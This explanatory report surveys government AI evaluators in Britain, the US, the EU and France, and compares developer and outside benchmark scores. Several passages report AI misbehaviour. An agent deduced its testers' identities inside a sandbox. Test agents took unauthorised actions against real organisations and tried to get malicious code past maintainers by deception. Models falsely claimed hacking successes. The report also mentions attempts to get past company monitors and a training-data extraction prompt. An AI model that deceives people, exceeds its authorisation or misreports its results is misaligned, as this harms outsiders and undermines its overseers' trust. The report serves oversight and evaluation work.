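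Another AISI experiment showed that a model can learn about its testers. The institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

AISI has also studied in five languages whether chatbots admit to being AI when users ask. Another study looked at whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. If agents can do this, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection. AISI's red-teaming staff have also tried to get past the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

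AISI gives away much of its software. Inspect, its testing platform, has been open source since April 2024. A newer tool, optstop, keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough. University groups with small budgets can use both, so AISI's work increases other evaluators' capacity as well as its own.

### The incident AISI disclosed in August 2026

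In late July, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, and the institute contained the problem within about an hour. It published its account in August.

The test compared seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

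AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had done this, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out the most the models could do. It says both choices have been common in tests of the most capable models. But it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved.

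The rate of about 8% (ten of 122 runs) is a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material it had left online, so the runs were not independent. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, helped with these changes, and AISI then resumed most of its testing. Developers released major models during the pause, including GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a security failure at a testing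 institute can reduce outside scrutiny when it is most useful.

When AISI disclosed the incident, it said it planned for METR to carry out an independent review and that the two were still settling the scope. METR understands this kind of testing as well as anyone outside the companies, but AISI is one of its funders, so the review would raise the same question about independence as when a developer pays its own evaluator. In October AISI published its own study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

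The incident has already led to a new test. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### CAISI and the American framework

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The two institutes had agreed that year to share access to models, exchange staff and run joint tests.

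In July 2026 the US institute and another country's institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. That conclusion suits the US government, but the second institute's participation makes it more credible.

In February, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions and to support rigorous measurement. These aims can conflict. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, publishing the finding would support rigorous measurement but could help foreign competitors.

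An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer may be legally free to refuse a test, but the government can take its product off the market by other means.

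By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Secrecy is easy to justify for detailed tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, but much harder to justify for the rules, such as which models the government tests, what result would delay a release and whether a company can appeal. Companies that don't know the rules can't tell whether the government treats them and their rivals alike, and the public can't tell whether a released model passed, failed or was never tested.

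### The EU's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that all these developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including those from weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

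European Commission officials can examine technical records and models, question a company's staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations. The channel could matter as much as the power to test, because staff know about in-house results that an outside evaluator might never think to ask for.

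The AI Office has few people for this work. The Next Web reported that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned that the office's resources seemed inadequate for its tasks. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing and other subjects. Schwab and colleagues report that the Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

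The office also buys technical assistance through a contract divided into five parts, each on a different large-scale risk. METR has a contract to support the office's methods for assessing loss of control. The contract gives METR some of the authority it lacks when it works at a developer's invitation, but METR may have to help a regulator scrutinise companies whose goodwill it needs.

### ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

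The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing two of the most capable models, Mythos 5 and GPT‑6 Astra, in September. Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to the models and was testing them. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) also cites the Commission's confirmation for Mythos 5. The confirmation did not include any results.

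ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, but access to Mythos 5 came five months after Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could surpass people at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to have access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

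Levy overstates the role of the law in presenting the tests as one of the first practical uses of Article 55 of the AI Act. According to Schwab and colleagues, Article 55 requires developers to test their own models, while other articles give the AI Office its supervisory powers. Anthropic had also agreed to provide access in June, before those powers took effect. ENISA's tests are therefore better evidence of what the EU can negotiate when a law is about to apply than of what it can compel.

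ENISA received Astra when it was already on the market, so the agency's findings could not affect the decision to launch. They could still help European hospitals, banks and power companies prepare for attacks that use such models.

The first reported use of the new powers was to request information rather than to run a test. By 9 September the Commission had asked several unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Developers that cooperate early may therefore face fewer formal demands, which gives them a reason to do so but makes the law's effect harder for outsiders to see.

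Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If the Act applies only to models already on the European market, the AI Office may have no authority over the testing stage, when these incidents happened. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that legislators had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face "from a corporate blog".

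The risk of US retaliation could also restrain the office, because most of the companies it supervises are American. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. A large fine against an AI developer could bring a similar response, so the Commission may hesitate to use powers the law clearly gives it.

### Joint tests and agreed methods

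AISI, CAISI and the AI Office take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led the network's three published joint tests also ran the models. These tests, most recently of AI agents in July 2025, are mainly for trying out methods and are not used to decide whether a company should release a model.

Members have since agreed on some principles. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they accepted that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, AISI reported. A system includes the tools, filters and instructions around a model, which can make the model safer or more dangerous. The members have not settled how to measure a system. This is a serious gap, because a developer can change a filter after an institute finishes testing, as OpenAI did after AISI got past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

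The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and published *Best Practice* (2026). This guidance covers the automated evaluation of language models, starting with defining the objective and then selecting suitable tests. Automated tests are the easiest to standardise, since another institute can run the same software. Agreement on automated tests is less useful for red-teaming, where results depend on the testers' ingenuity, or for studies of how much a model helps a novice.

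National influence is visible here too. NIST says the preliminary consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on benchmarks. This may be because CAISI's guidance is good, but a member that writes down its methods early can also more easily shape what the others adopt.

### What only states can do, and what weakens them

Governments have information about weapons and hostile countries that they will not share with a university or a private firm. AISI argues that this gives state evaluators a unique ability to assess threats to national security. For instance, to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, testers need to know which steps people usually fail at, and publishing that knowledge would be dangerous. But outsiders can't check a finding that rests on classified material, so they have to trust the institute, much as readers of METR's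 report on Anthropic had to trust METR.

A state can also fund the same tests for years, which a temporary grant can't guarantee. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models was useful partly because it had made similar measurements in 2025. But governments have shown that they can quickly redirect an institute's work. The British, American and Canadian institutes and the international network have all dropped "safety" from their names. According to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government press release, the network's new name reflects a change of focus towards the science of measurement. Institutes can still study safety under a new name, as AISI clearly does.

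Public institutes, like universities, struggle to match what AI companies pay. AISI recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford in its first months, so some people will accept a public salary. Keeping them may be harder, since developers value experience in testing unreleased models.

Institutes without legal powers also need to stay on good terms with developers. AISI expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. These partnerships give the institute knowledge and access, but also tie it more closely to companies whose models it may test.

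### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have gone as far as these three. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They left out the United States and China. By 30 July 2026 they had found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. A provision could be anything from a binding law to an unpassed bill or a line in a strategy document.

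| Feature | Provisions, out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Allows or requires self-assessment | 90 |
| Allows or requires an independent evaluator | 30 |
| Gives the task to a national authority | 30 |
| Sets up institutes, tools or programmes without requiring anyone to test | 23 |
| Has binding legal force | 6 |

The categories overlap because some rules let a company choose between assessing itself and hiring an outside evaluator. Self-assessment is still by far the most common approach. Even the EU's binding rules don't require developers to involve an outside evaluator, according to Schwab and colleagues.

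Independent evaluation mostly appears where existing systems of supervision already used it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, expects financial firms to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. These reviews are an ordinary precaution for banks, and they cover how safely a bank uses AI, not what the underlying model can do.

Most of the provisions also name a kind of test without saying what counts as passing. Only two call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the central question for biological weapons. A developer could comply with many of these rules by running an easy test and declaring the result satisfactory.

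Some governments influence companies without binding law. Japan imposes testing requirements on companies that want to sell AI to the government, and requires another check after a major model update. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there treat ministry guidance as mandatory. Counting only binding laws therefore understates the pressure on companies in some countries. Counting provisions can also exaggerate a country's activity. Australia has 25 provisions, but 13 come from the state of New South Wales.

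The survey's summary says that only the EU imposes a binding duty of evaluation on companies that build models, but its detailed findings also identify a South Korean law that does so. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with similar duties, but none had passed.

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others, including the institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada and France, can report a dangerous fault but can't make the developer fix it.

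## Public evaluators in France

France launched the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025 as a partnership between four existing public bodies. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) explains that INESIA has no legal personality of its own. It therefore depends on its members for staff, equipment and contracts.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) steer the partnership. The SGDSN coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the DGE is the economy ministry's department for business and industry.

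### What the four members bring

| Member | Ordinary work | Contribution to testing AI |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Defends the state and critical services against cyberattacks | Knowledge of how attackers work and which systems matter most |
| Inria | Public research in computer science | Researchers, and leadership of the research programme |
| LNE | Measures and tests products | Test methods and long experience of evaluating AI |
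| PEReN | Gives regulators technical help with digital companies | Experience of examining companies' software from outside |

LNE has the longest record of testing. By February 2025, it had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems, according to LNE (2025). Most of this work must predate today's general-purpose models, and testing an image classifier is much simpler than testing an agent that works for hours with many tools. But AI evaluation often lacks LNE's main skill, which is producing measurements that another laboratory can repeat and giving them a realistic margin of error.

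ANSSI had also worked with the other three before INESIA existed. It led an analysis of the cyber risks of AI with Inria, LNE, PEReN, the data protection authority (CNIL) and the defence ministry's AI agency. Nineteen countries signed the analysis. ANSSI then based a crisis exercise on it, in which participants dealt with a cyberattack on an AI system (ANSSI, 2025).

PEReN works with RegalIA, an Inria project that began in 2020. RegalIA builds tools to find out how the algorithms of platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Evaluators with only black-box access to an AI model face a similar problem.

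Inria and LNE had planned something more ambitious. In May 2024 they signed an agreement to set up an AI evaluation centre for research, experiments and inspection "at the highest level worldwide". LNE's *AI* (2024) lists three objectives:

- research on security risks and on methods for evaluating general-purpose models
- new tests and test facilities for companies and public bodies, with priority for systems that the EU's AI Act covers
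- a recurring international campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform particular tasks.

INESIA adopted much of this plan eight months later, including its close connection to the AI Act. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, said at the launch that this connection distinguished INESIA from other countries' institutes. The British institute concentrates on the most capable models, whereas INESIA was also meant to supply measures and test protocols for the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency, which apply to many ordinary systems as well. The partnership's remit is so wide that it could spend all its time on hospital software and recruitment tools and never test a frontier model.

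### What INESIA has published

The first publications from INESIA went the other way and concentrated on national security. They appeared on 7 December 2026, 22 months after the launch, at a conference where the institute presented its work. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes four lines of work:

- **Cybersecurity:** how far models can contribute to an attack on a computer system.
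- **AI agents:** described in the same words as the cybersecurity work, so it is unclear how the two differ.
- **Weapons:** how much sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models share.
- **Information manipulation:** where models stand on the competing narratives in public debate.

The heading for the weapons work also covers radiological, nuclear and explosive risks, but ANSSI mentions measurements only for biology and chemistry. Measuring what a model knows also does not show whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

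ANSSI says the results on information manipulation help the state detect and describe foreign influence campaigns. But to measure a model's position on a disputed subject, someone has to decide which narratives to include and what counts as a neutral answer. A body steered by the defence secretariat is an awkward choice for that, though publishing the questions and scoring rules would let others check its judgement.

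### Tests on a road tunnel and the Linux kernel

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on AI and cybersecurity the same day. They tested models on several kinds of problems, including finding flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They also built a replica of a road tunnel, and models took control of its fans, according to Boero (2026) in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*.

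The tunnel is the more unusual test because most published hacking tests end when the model has reached a file or taken over a computer. In a real tunnel, the fans clear smoke during a fire, so an attacker who controlled them could endanger lives without stealing any data. With a replica, evaluators can safely test whether a model can get from a computer network to physical equipment. The test also requires people who know how such equipment works, and a national cybersecurity agency is more likely to have them than a university group or a small nonprofit.

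The models also claimed successes that had not happened. An evaluator who believed them would overestimate their abilities. If a model really succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and falsely claims success in a share c of its failures, then

claimed success rate = s + (1 − s) × c

A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts and falsely claims success in a quarter of the rest would report a success rate of 40%, and half of its claims would be false. The evaluator therefore has to check every claimed break-in independently. This is easy in a tunnel, where the evaluator can check whether the fans respond. In the Linux kernel, an expert may need hours to decide whether a reported flaw is real.

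False claims also make the models less useful outside the laboratory. They waste attackers' time and can waste defenders' time too. ANSSI points out that models able to analyse source code could help find vulnerabilities quickly. A security team that receives a long list of suspected flaws still has to check which ones are real.

The tunnel result shows that models could take control of one replica under conditions that ANSSI and its partners chose. How worrying this is depends on factors such as how closely the replica's defences matched a working tunnel's, how much help the models had and how many attempts they needed. LeMagIT's *IA et sécurité* (2026) reports a broader conclusion from INESIA's work, that frontier models are speeding up automated attacks. This agrees with what the British institute has found in its simulated networks.

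### A tool for finding personal data in models

PEReN, Inria and ANSSI released a second piece of work, PANAME, on 7 December, this time with the CNIL. It is a free, open-source software library that attacks a model to find out whether it has retained personal data from its training. *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026) describes a well-known case in which asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was enough to make it reveal data.

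A published tool, unlike a single evaluation, lets anyone test a new model as soon as they have access to it. A developer could use it before release, and a regulator or a customer could repeat the test afterwards. The public bodies decide how the test works even when a company runs it. However, the tool needs regular updates, because a model that resists every attack in the library can still leak personal data under a new attack. Developers who know the attacks could also block only those attacks without removing the data.

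LNE did not take part in either release, although the number of AI evaluations it has done is higher than any published for the other members. It may have been busy with INESIA's other work, such as support for the AI Act.

French public bodies also compare models for ordinary use. Early in 2025, Inria was preparing a public ranking of models' performance in French, together with LNE, Hugging Face, the state's AI coordination team and GENCI, the public company that provides national supercomputers. One of its tests would use questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. These questions test French and the French curriculum in a way that translated American benchmarks don't. But past exam papers are easy to find online, so the answers may be in the models' training data.

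A separate government tool, Compar:IA, opened in October 2024 and lets the public compare chatbots in French. A year later it had more than a thousand visits a day, and large developers had started using it, according to *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. Developers' interest suggests the tool is useful, but they could tune their models to please its visitors, as some did for Chatbot Arena.

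### Money, staff and computing power

Inria has €13.5 million for a research programme on evaluating AI, the clearest figure for French capacity. The programme is meant to assess the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. Inria announced it on 22 September 2026, 28 months after signing its agreement with LNE. The money comes under France 2030, the state's investment plan, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

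LaLIST's notice does not state the programme's duration, which determines the yearly amount. The table shows how many research staff the sum would pay for, assuming each costs €100,000 a year and the programme spends nothing on computing.

| Assumed duration | Money per year | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | €4.5 million | 45 |
| 5 years | €2.7 million | 27 |

Either would be a substantial research group by academic standards. The Princeton-led leaderboard's runs cost about $40,000, so €13.5 million could pay for many tests of public models. But it is a modest sum next to what leading evaluators elsewhere have raised. METR alone announced about $71 million in commitments in six months.

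The Inria programme's budget is also small compared with other French spending on AI. The state planned to spend €1.1 billion on its AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, about 80 times as much. In December 2026 it announced a €200 million cybersecurity plan. *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l’IA défensive* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that €130 million of this will go to AI for digital defence, almost ten times the Inria programme's budget. The plan could finance tools that ANSSI finds useful, but it is not a budget for evaluating models.

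French AI programmes have also been slow to spend their money. By 30 June 2025, six months before the end of the 2023–2025 period, the state had used only 35% of the planned funds. The Cour des comptes blames the slow start of most schemes. The planned total was a third lower than the government had first announced. If the evaluation programme follows the same pattern, much of its €13.5 million will reach researchers years after the announcement, when they will be testing quite different models.

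INESIA's own budget is harder to establish. ANSSI's account of the December conference gives neither a budget nor a staff number. The French Sénat puts the SGDSN's 2026 budget at €318 million, an increase of €23 million, but that covers the whole secretariat, including all of ANSSI's work, not just AI testing. The Cour des comptes counts more than 4,000 AI researchers in France. INESIA's members could recruit from this group, but few of these researchers evaluate frontier models.

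INESIA's members can use national facilities for computing power. Inria and GENCI prepared France's bid to join the EU's "AI Factories", which give companies, researchers and public bodies a single place to apply for computing time on European supercomputers. The state is also paying for a new supercomputer. Inria's description of these facilities mentions no share reserved for evaluation, so evaluators may have to compete for time with companies building models.

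### Comparison with the British institute

Few of these figures are comparable with British ones. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, all working for one organisation. The French equivalent would be the number of full-time staff that the four members assign to INESIA, but ANSSI does not give this number. Comparing AISI with the entire staff of ANSSI or Inria would greatly overstate France's capacity, and INESIA has no employees of its own to count.

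The Alignment Project, to which AISI belongs, has a total budget of £27 million, more than twice that of the Inria programme. The comparison is rough because several organisations contribute to the project, and only some of the AI safety research it funds concerns testing.

The international joint tests are a fairer comparison because both countries took part in the same exercises. The United Kingdom led and ran models in all three, while France ran models in one and wrote some of the tasks for the last. The first took place before INESIA existed. French evaluators could therefore help design and run tests, but they did so less often than British evaluators. These records end in mid-2025, and France may have become more active since.

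AISI published evaluations of named models throughout 2026, including Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. INESIA did not publish its first results until December. Late results are less useful to anyone deciding whether to use a model now, though a slow evaluation can still be a good one, and the tunnel replica probably took a long time to build.

### Access to foreign models

Most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and as trying to gain influence through its safety expertise. Getting access to models is a particular problem for INESIA because the companies whose models it most needs to test make their decisions abroad.

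INESIA can use models already on the market for many purposes, such as studying whether criminals could use them to attack a tunnel. To test unreleased models, it would need an agreement with the developer or the legal power to require access. ANSSI's account of INESIA's work mentions neither and does not name the models it has tested.

France has some advantages in negotiating access to AI models. According to the Cour des comptes, it hosts more research and decision-making centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country. A company with a large office in Paris has a reason to stay on good terms with the French government. However, a local research team may have no say over who sees an unreleased model.

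French evaluators are more likely to gain access to models through the EU's AI Office, which can legally demand it but has few staff. INESIA's work supports the application of the AI Act at European level, and French evaluators could supply some of the expertise the office lacks. The office would then decide which models to examine and what to publish, so France would lose some control over how the results are used.

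INESIA's plans for 2027 are partly meant to make it a more useful partner. It intends to strengthen its test methods, follow the diagnosis of AI incidents, and work more closely with other French evaluators and with foreign institutes. It also wants "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, meaning that France should be able to red-team models without relying on foreign specialists, though such skills help most when an evaluator has access to a model.

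### A partnership or an authority

Building INESIA from existing bodies let France launch it six days before the Paris AI summit began, without first recruiting staff or passing a law to create an agency. The members had already been working together on evaluation for more than a year. Specialists also stay in organisations that do related work, so an ANSSI engineer who tests a model's hacking ability can learn from colleagues who deal with real attacks. That would be harder in a separate institute. Each member has its own funding, so the government could not end all French testing by cutting one budget.

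The same choice has disadvantages. INESIA has no legal personality, so one of its members or the state has to sign contracts with developers, hire evaluators and own computers. A developer sharing an unreleased model would want to know exactly who is responsible for protecting it, which is harder to settle among four organisations with different security rules. The members can also move staff to other work. ANSSI, for example, would presumably put responding to a major cyberattack ahead of an AI evaluation.

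The Cour des comptes found this kind of problem in French AI policy more generally. In the first phase of the national strategy, from 2018 to 2022, it found a complex interplay between many bodies and incomplete records of spending. Governance remained complex in the second phase, despite some improvements and several examples of successful coordination. INESIA might become one of the successes, since it has only four members and they know one another well, but the two departments that steer it have different priorities.

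Supporters of a national authority want a body with its own staff, budget and legal mandate. Such a body could plan several years ahead, answer publicly for its results and keep testing when other work became urgent. If the law also gave it the right to publish, neither a minister nor a developer could easily suppress an unwelcome finding.

A French authority would have less power than its name suggests, though, because the AI Office already supervises general-purpose models. If the authority issued its own orders about those models, it would duplicate the Office's work and might conflict with it. The authority would also take time to set up and would compete with the four members for the same few specialists, so France could test less during the transition than it does now.

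A smaller reform would address most of the weaknesses. France could give INESIA legal personality, a multi-year budget and a core of permanent staff, and leave enforcement to the EU. The four members would still lend specialists for particular tests. The institute could then sign access agreements in its own name, and outsiders could judge it by its budget and headcount. The reform would not settle whether the institute could criticise a company that the government wants to succeed.

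### The state as evaluator, backer and customer

The French government wants strong French AI companies, of which Mistral is the best known. In early 2023, only one French company was building generative models, according to the Cour des comptes. The state then redirected part of its AI funding to generative AI, and about ten companies were working on it by 2025. The new cybersecurity plan also sets aside money for French industry.

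The state is also an important customer. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the state barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model instead, to protect sensitive data. Seven months earlier, the Cour des comptes had criticised the government for making too little use of public purchasing to spread AI in public services. It also wanted the state to use innovative purchasing to strengthen the market for technology suppliers, especially French ones.

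These interests also exist within INESIA. The DGE, which helps steer the institute, also runs schemes to encourage businesses to adopt AI. Inria coordinates the research side of the national AI strategy and created Probabl, a company that develops a widely used library of machine-learning software. Karteek Alahari, one of Inria's scientific directors, calls Inria "a neutral actor". It is certainly more neutral than a developer testing its own product, but it would be in a difficult position if its evaluators found a serious fault in a French model that the government had just given to officials.

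The state is also a customer, which gives it a good reason to want honest tests. If a model used across the civil service leaks data or invents answers, the government suffers directly. In 2023 the state's digital directorate tried out an AI assistant for staff at public service centres and found critical weaknesses in the quality of its answers and the tracing of its sources. The state's interest as a backer is more likely to affect what it publishes than how it tests models for its own use, because a public report of a fault in a Mistral model, for example, could lose the company customers abroad.

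The conflict could also distort findings about foreign models. A government that promotes technological independence benefits when American or Chinese models look unsafe. Britain and the United States face similar conflicts and could address them in much the same way. INESIA could run each test on French and foreign models under the same conditions and publish all the results together. It could also ask another country's institute to repeat the tests on French models. Readers could then see whether the institute was harder on foreign companies than on French ones.

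France already has a public body, the Cour des comptes, that criticises the government under rules that protect its independence. Its members have independent status in law. Before publishing a report on its own initiative, the court sends the draft to the ministers and organisations concerned. It must consider their replies and prints them in an annex, but it alone decides whether to publish. Several members of the court review each report, so no single author decides the conclusions.

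The same procedure would suit an AI evaluator. A developer could point out errors and have its objections published in full, but could not delete a finding, except for details that attackers could use. However, the court's independence also comes from its legal status, and a partnership steered by two government departments lacks that protection.

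## Where company and outside results agree or differ

Cases in which a developer and outsiders examined the same model should show whether the outsiders' findings deserve more trust. Such cases are rare, and the two sides usually tested different versions or used different questions or amounts of computing power. Several of the best-documented cases date from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since replaced those models, but the cases still show how gaps between results arise.

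### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved around 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published an o3 score closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

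| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25%, with a second score of 10% or less | About 10% |
| Version of o3 | Unreleased | Public, tuned for chat and products |
| Effort | "Aggressive" use of computing power, perhaps with a stronger scaffold | Epoch's standard scaffold and limits |
| Questions | Probably 180 | 290 |

Differences in computing effort probably explain most of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. Elliot Glazer, who worked on the benchmark at Epoch, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement included two very different scores for the model. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Epoch's result matched the lower one. If OpenAI got both scores from the same model and questions, its choice of settings alone produced a gap as large as the one between the two organisations.

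The different question sets can't explain the whole gap between the scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included all 180, those 45 answers alone would give o3 a score of about 16%.

OpenAI's 25% figure for o3 may therefore have been accurate for the version and settings the company used. But Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that level of performance from the model.

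After the o3 announcement, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but a set of 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. According to The Decoder, a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the material. The difference between OpenAI's own two scores is some evidence that o3 had not memorised the answers, since a model that had would probably not need much computing power to repeat them.

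Epoch published a score for o3 well below the headline score from the company that had paid for the benchmark, so the funding did not stop it from reporting an unwelcome result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the benchmark's 350 problems (42%) because of errors. Both organisations had tested o3 on the problems before these corrections. Such errors probably lower scores more often than they raise them, because a correct answer will not match a wrong answer key.

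Other limits on Epoch's tests lowered scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit per problem tenfold because models were increasingly running out. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest problems in July 2025, it was in a hurry and had trouble connecting to the model, so it scored interrupted attempts on 8 of the 48 problems as they stood, usually marking them wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, and would have scored at most about 19% if all eight attempts had succeeded. Epoch published the low score although xAI had paid for the test.

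For a later study, OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on the benchmark 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. This lets a developer use its best set-up while an outsider controls the scoring, but the outsider has to trust the developer's account of how it produced the answers.

### Effort settings and private questions in 2026

The effort setting makes at least as much difference with current models. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models by a combined score on nine tests, published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 of 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. The tester, model and questions were the same for both scores, so a company and an outsider that chose different settings could disagree just as widely and both report their results correctly.

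The October update also raised the share of the combined score that comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers to 60%, from 40% in September and 20% before that. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September that private questions make it harder for developers to game the tests. If a model saw public questions in training, an outsider who uses the same questions will reproduce the inflated score. A company and an outsider can therefore agree on a public benchmark simply because both used the same compromised test.

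After the update, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tests probably account for more of this change than private ones do, and the results on individual tests don't support the conclusion that open-weight developers had been training on the public questions. The gap was widest on two tests that Artificial Analysis does not count as private. It was 31 points on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and 29 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks. On a private set of physics questions, it was 27 points.

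Private questions also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see, and Epoch took until June 2026 to correct FrontierMath, most of which is private. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Epoch avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, by running it on another company's computers. The connection failed so often that Epoch tested the model on only 100 problems, which made the result less precise.

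### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as an ordinary customer would, except that both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the exercise (OpenAI, 2025).

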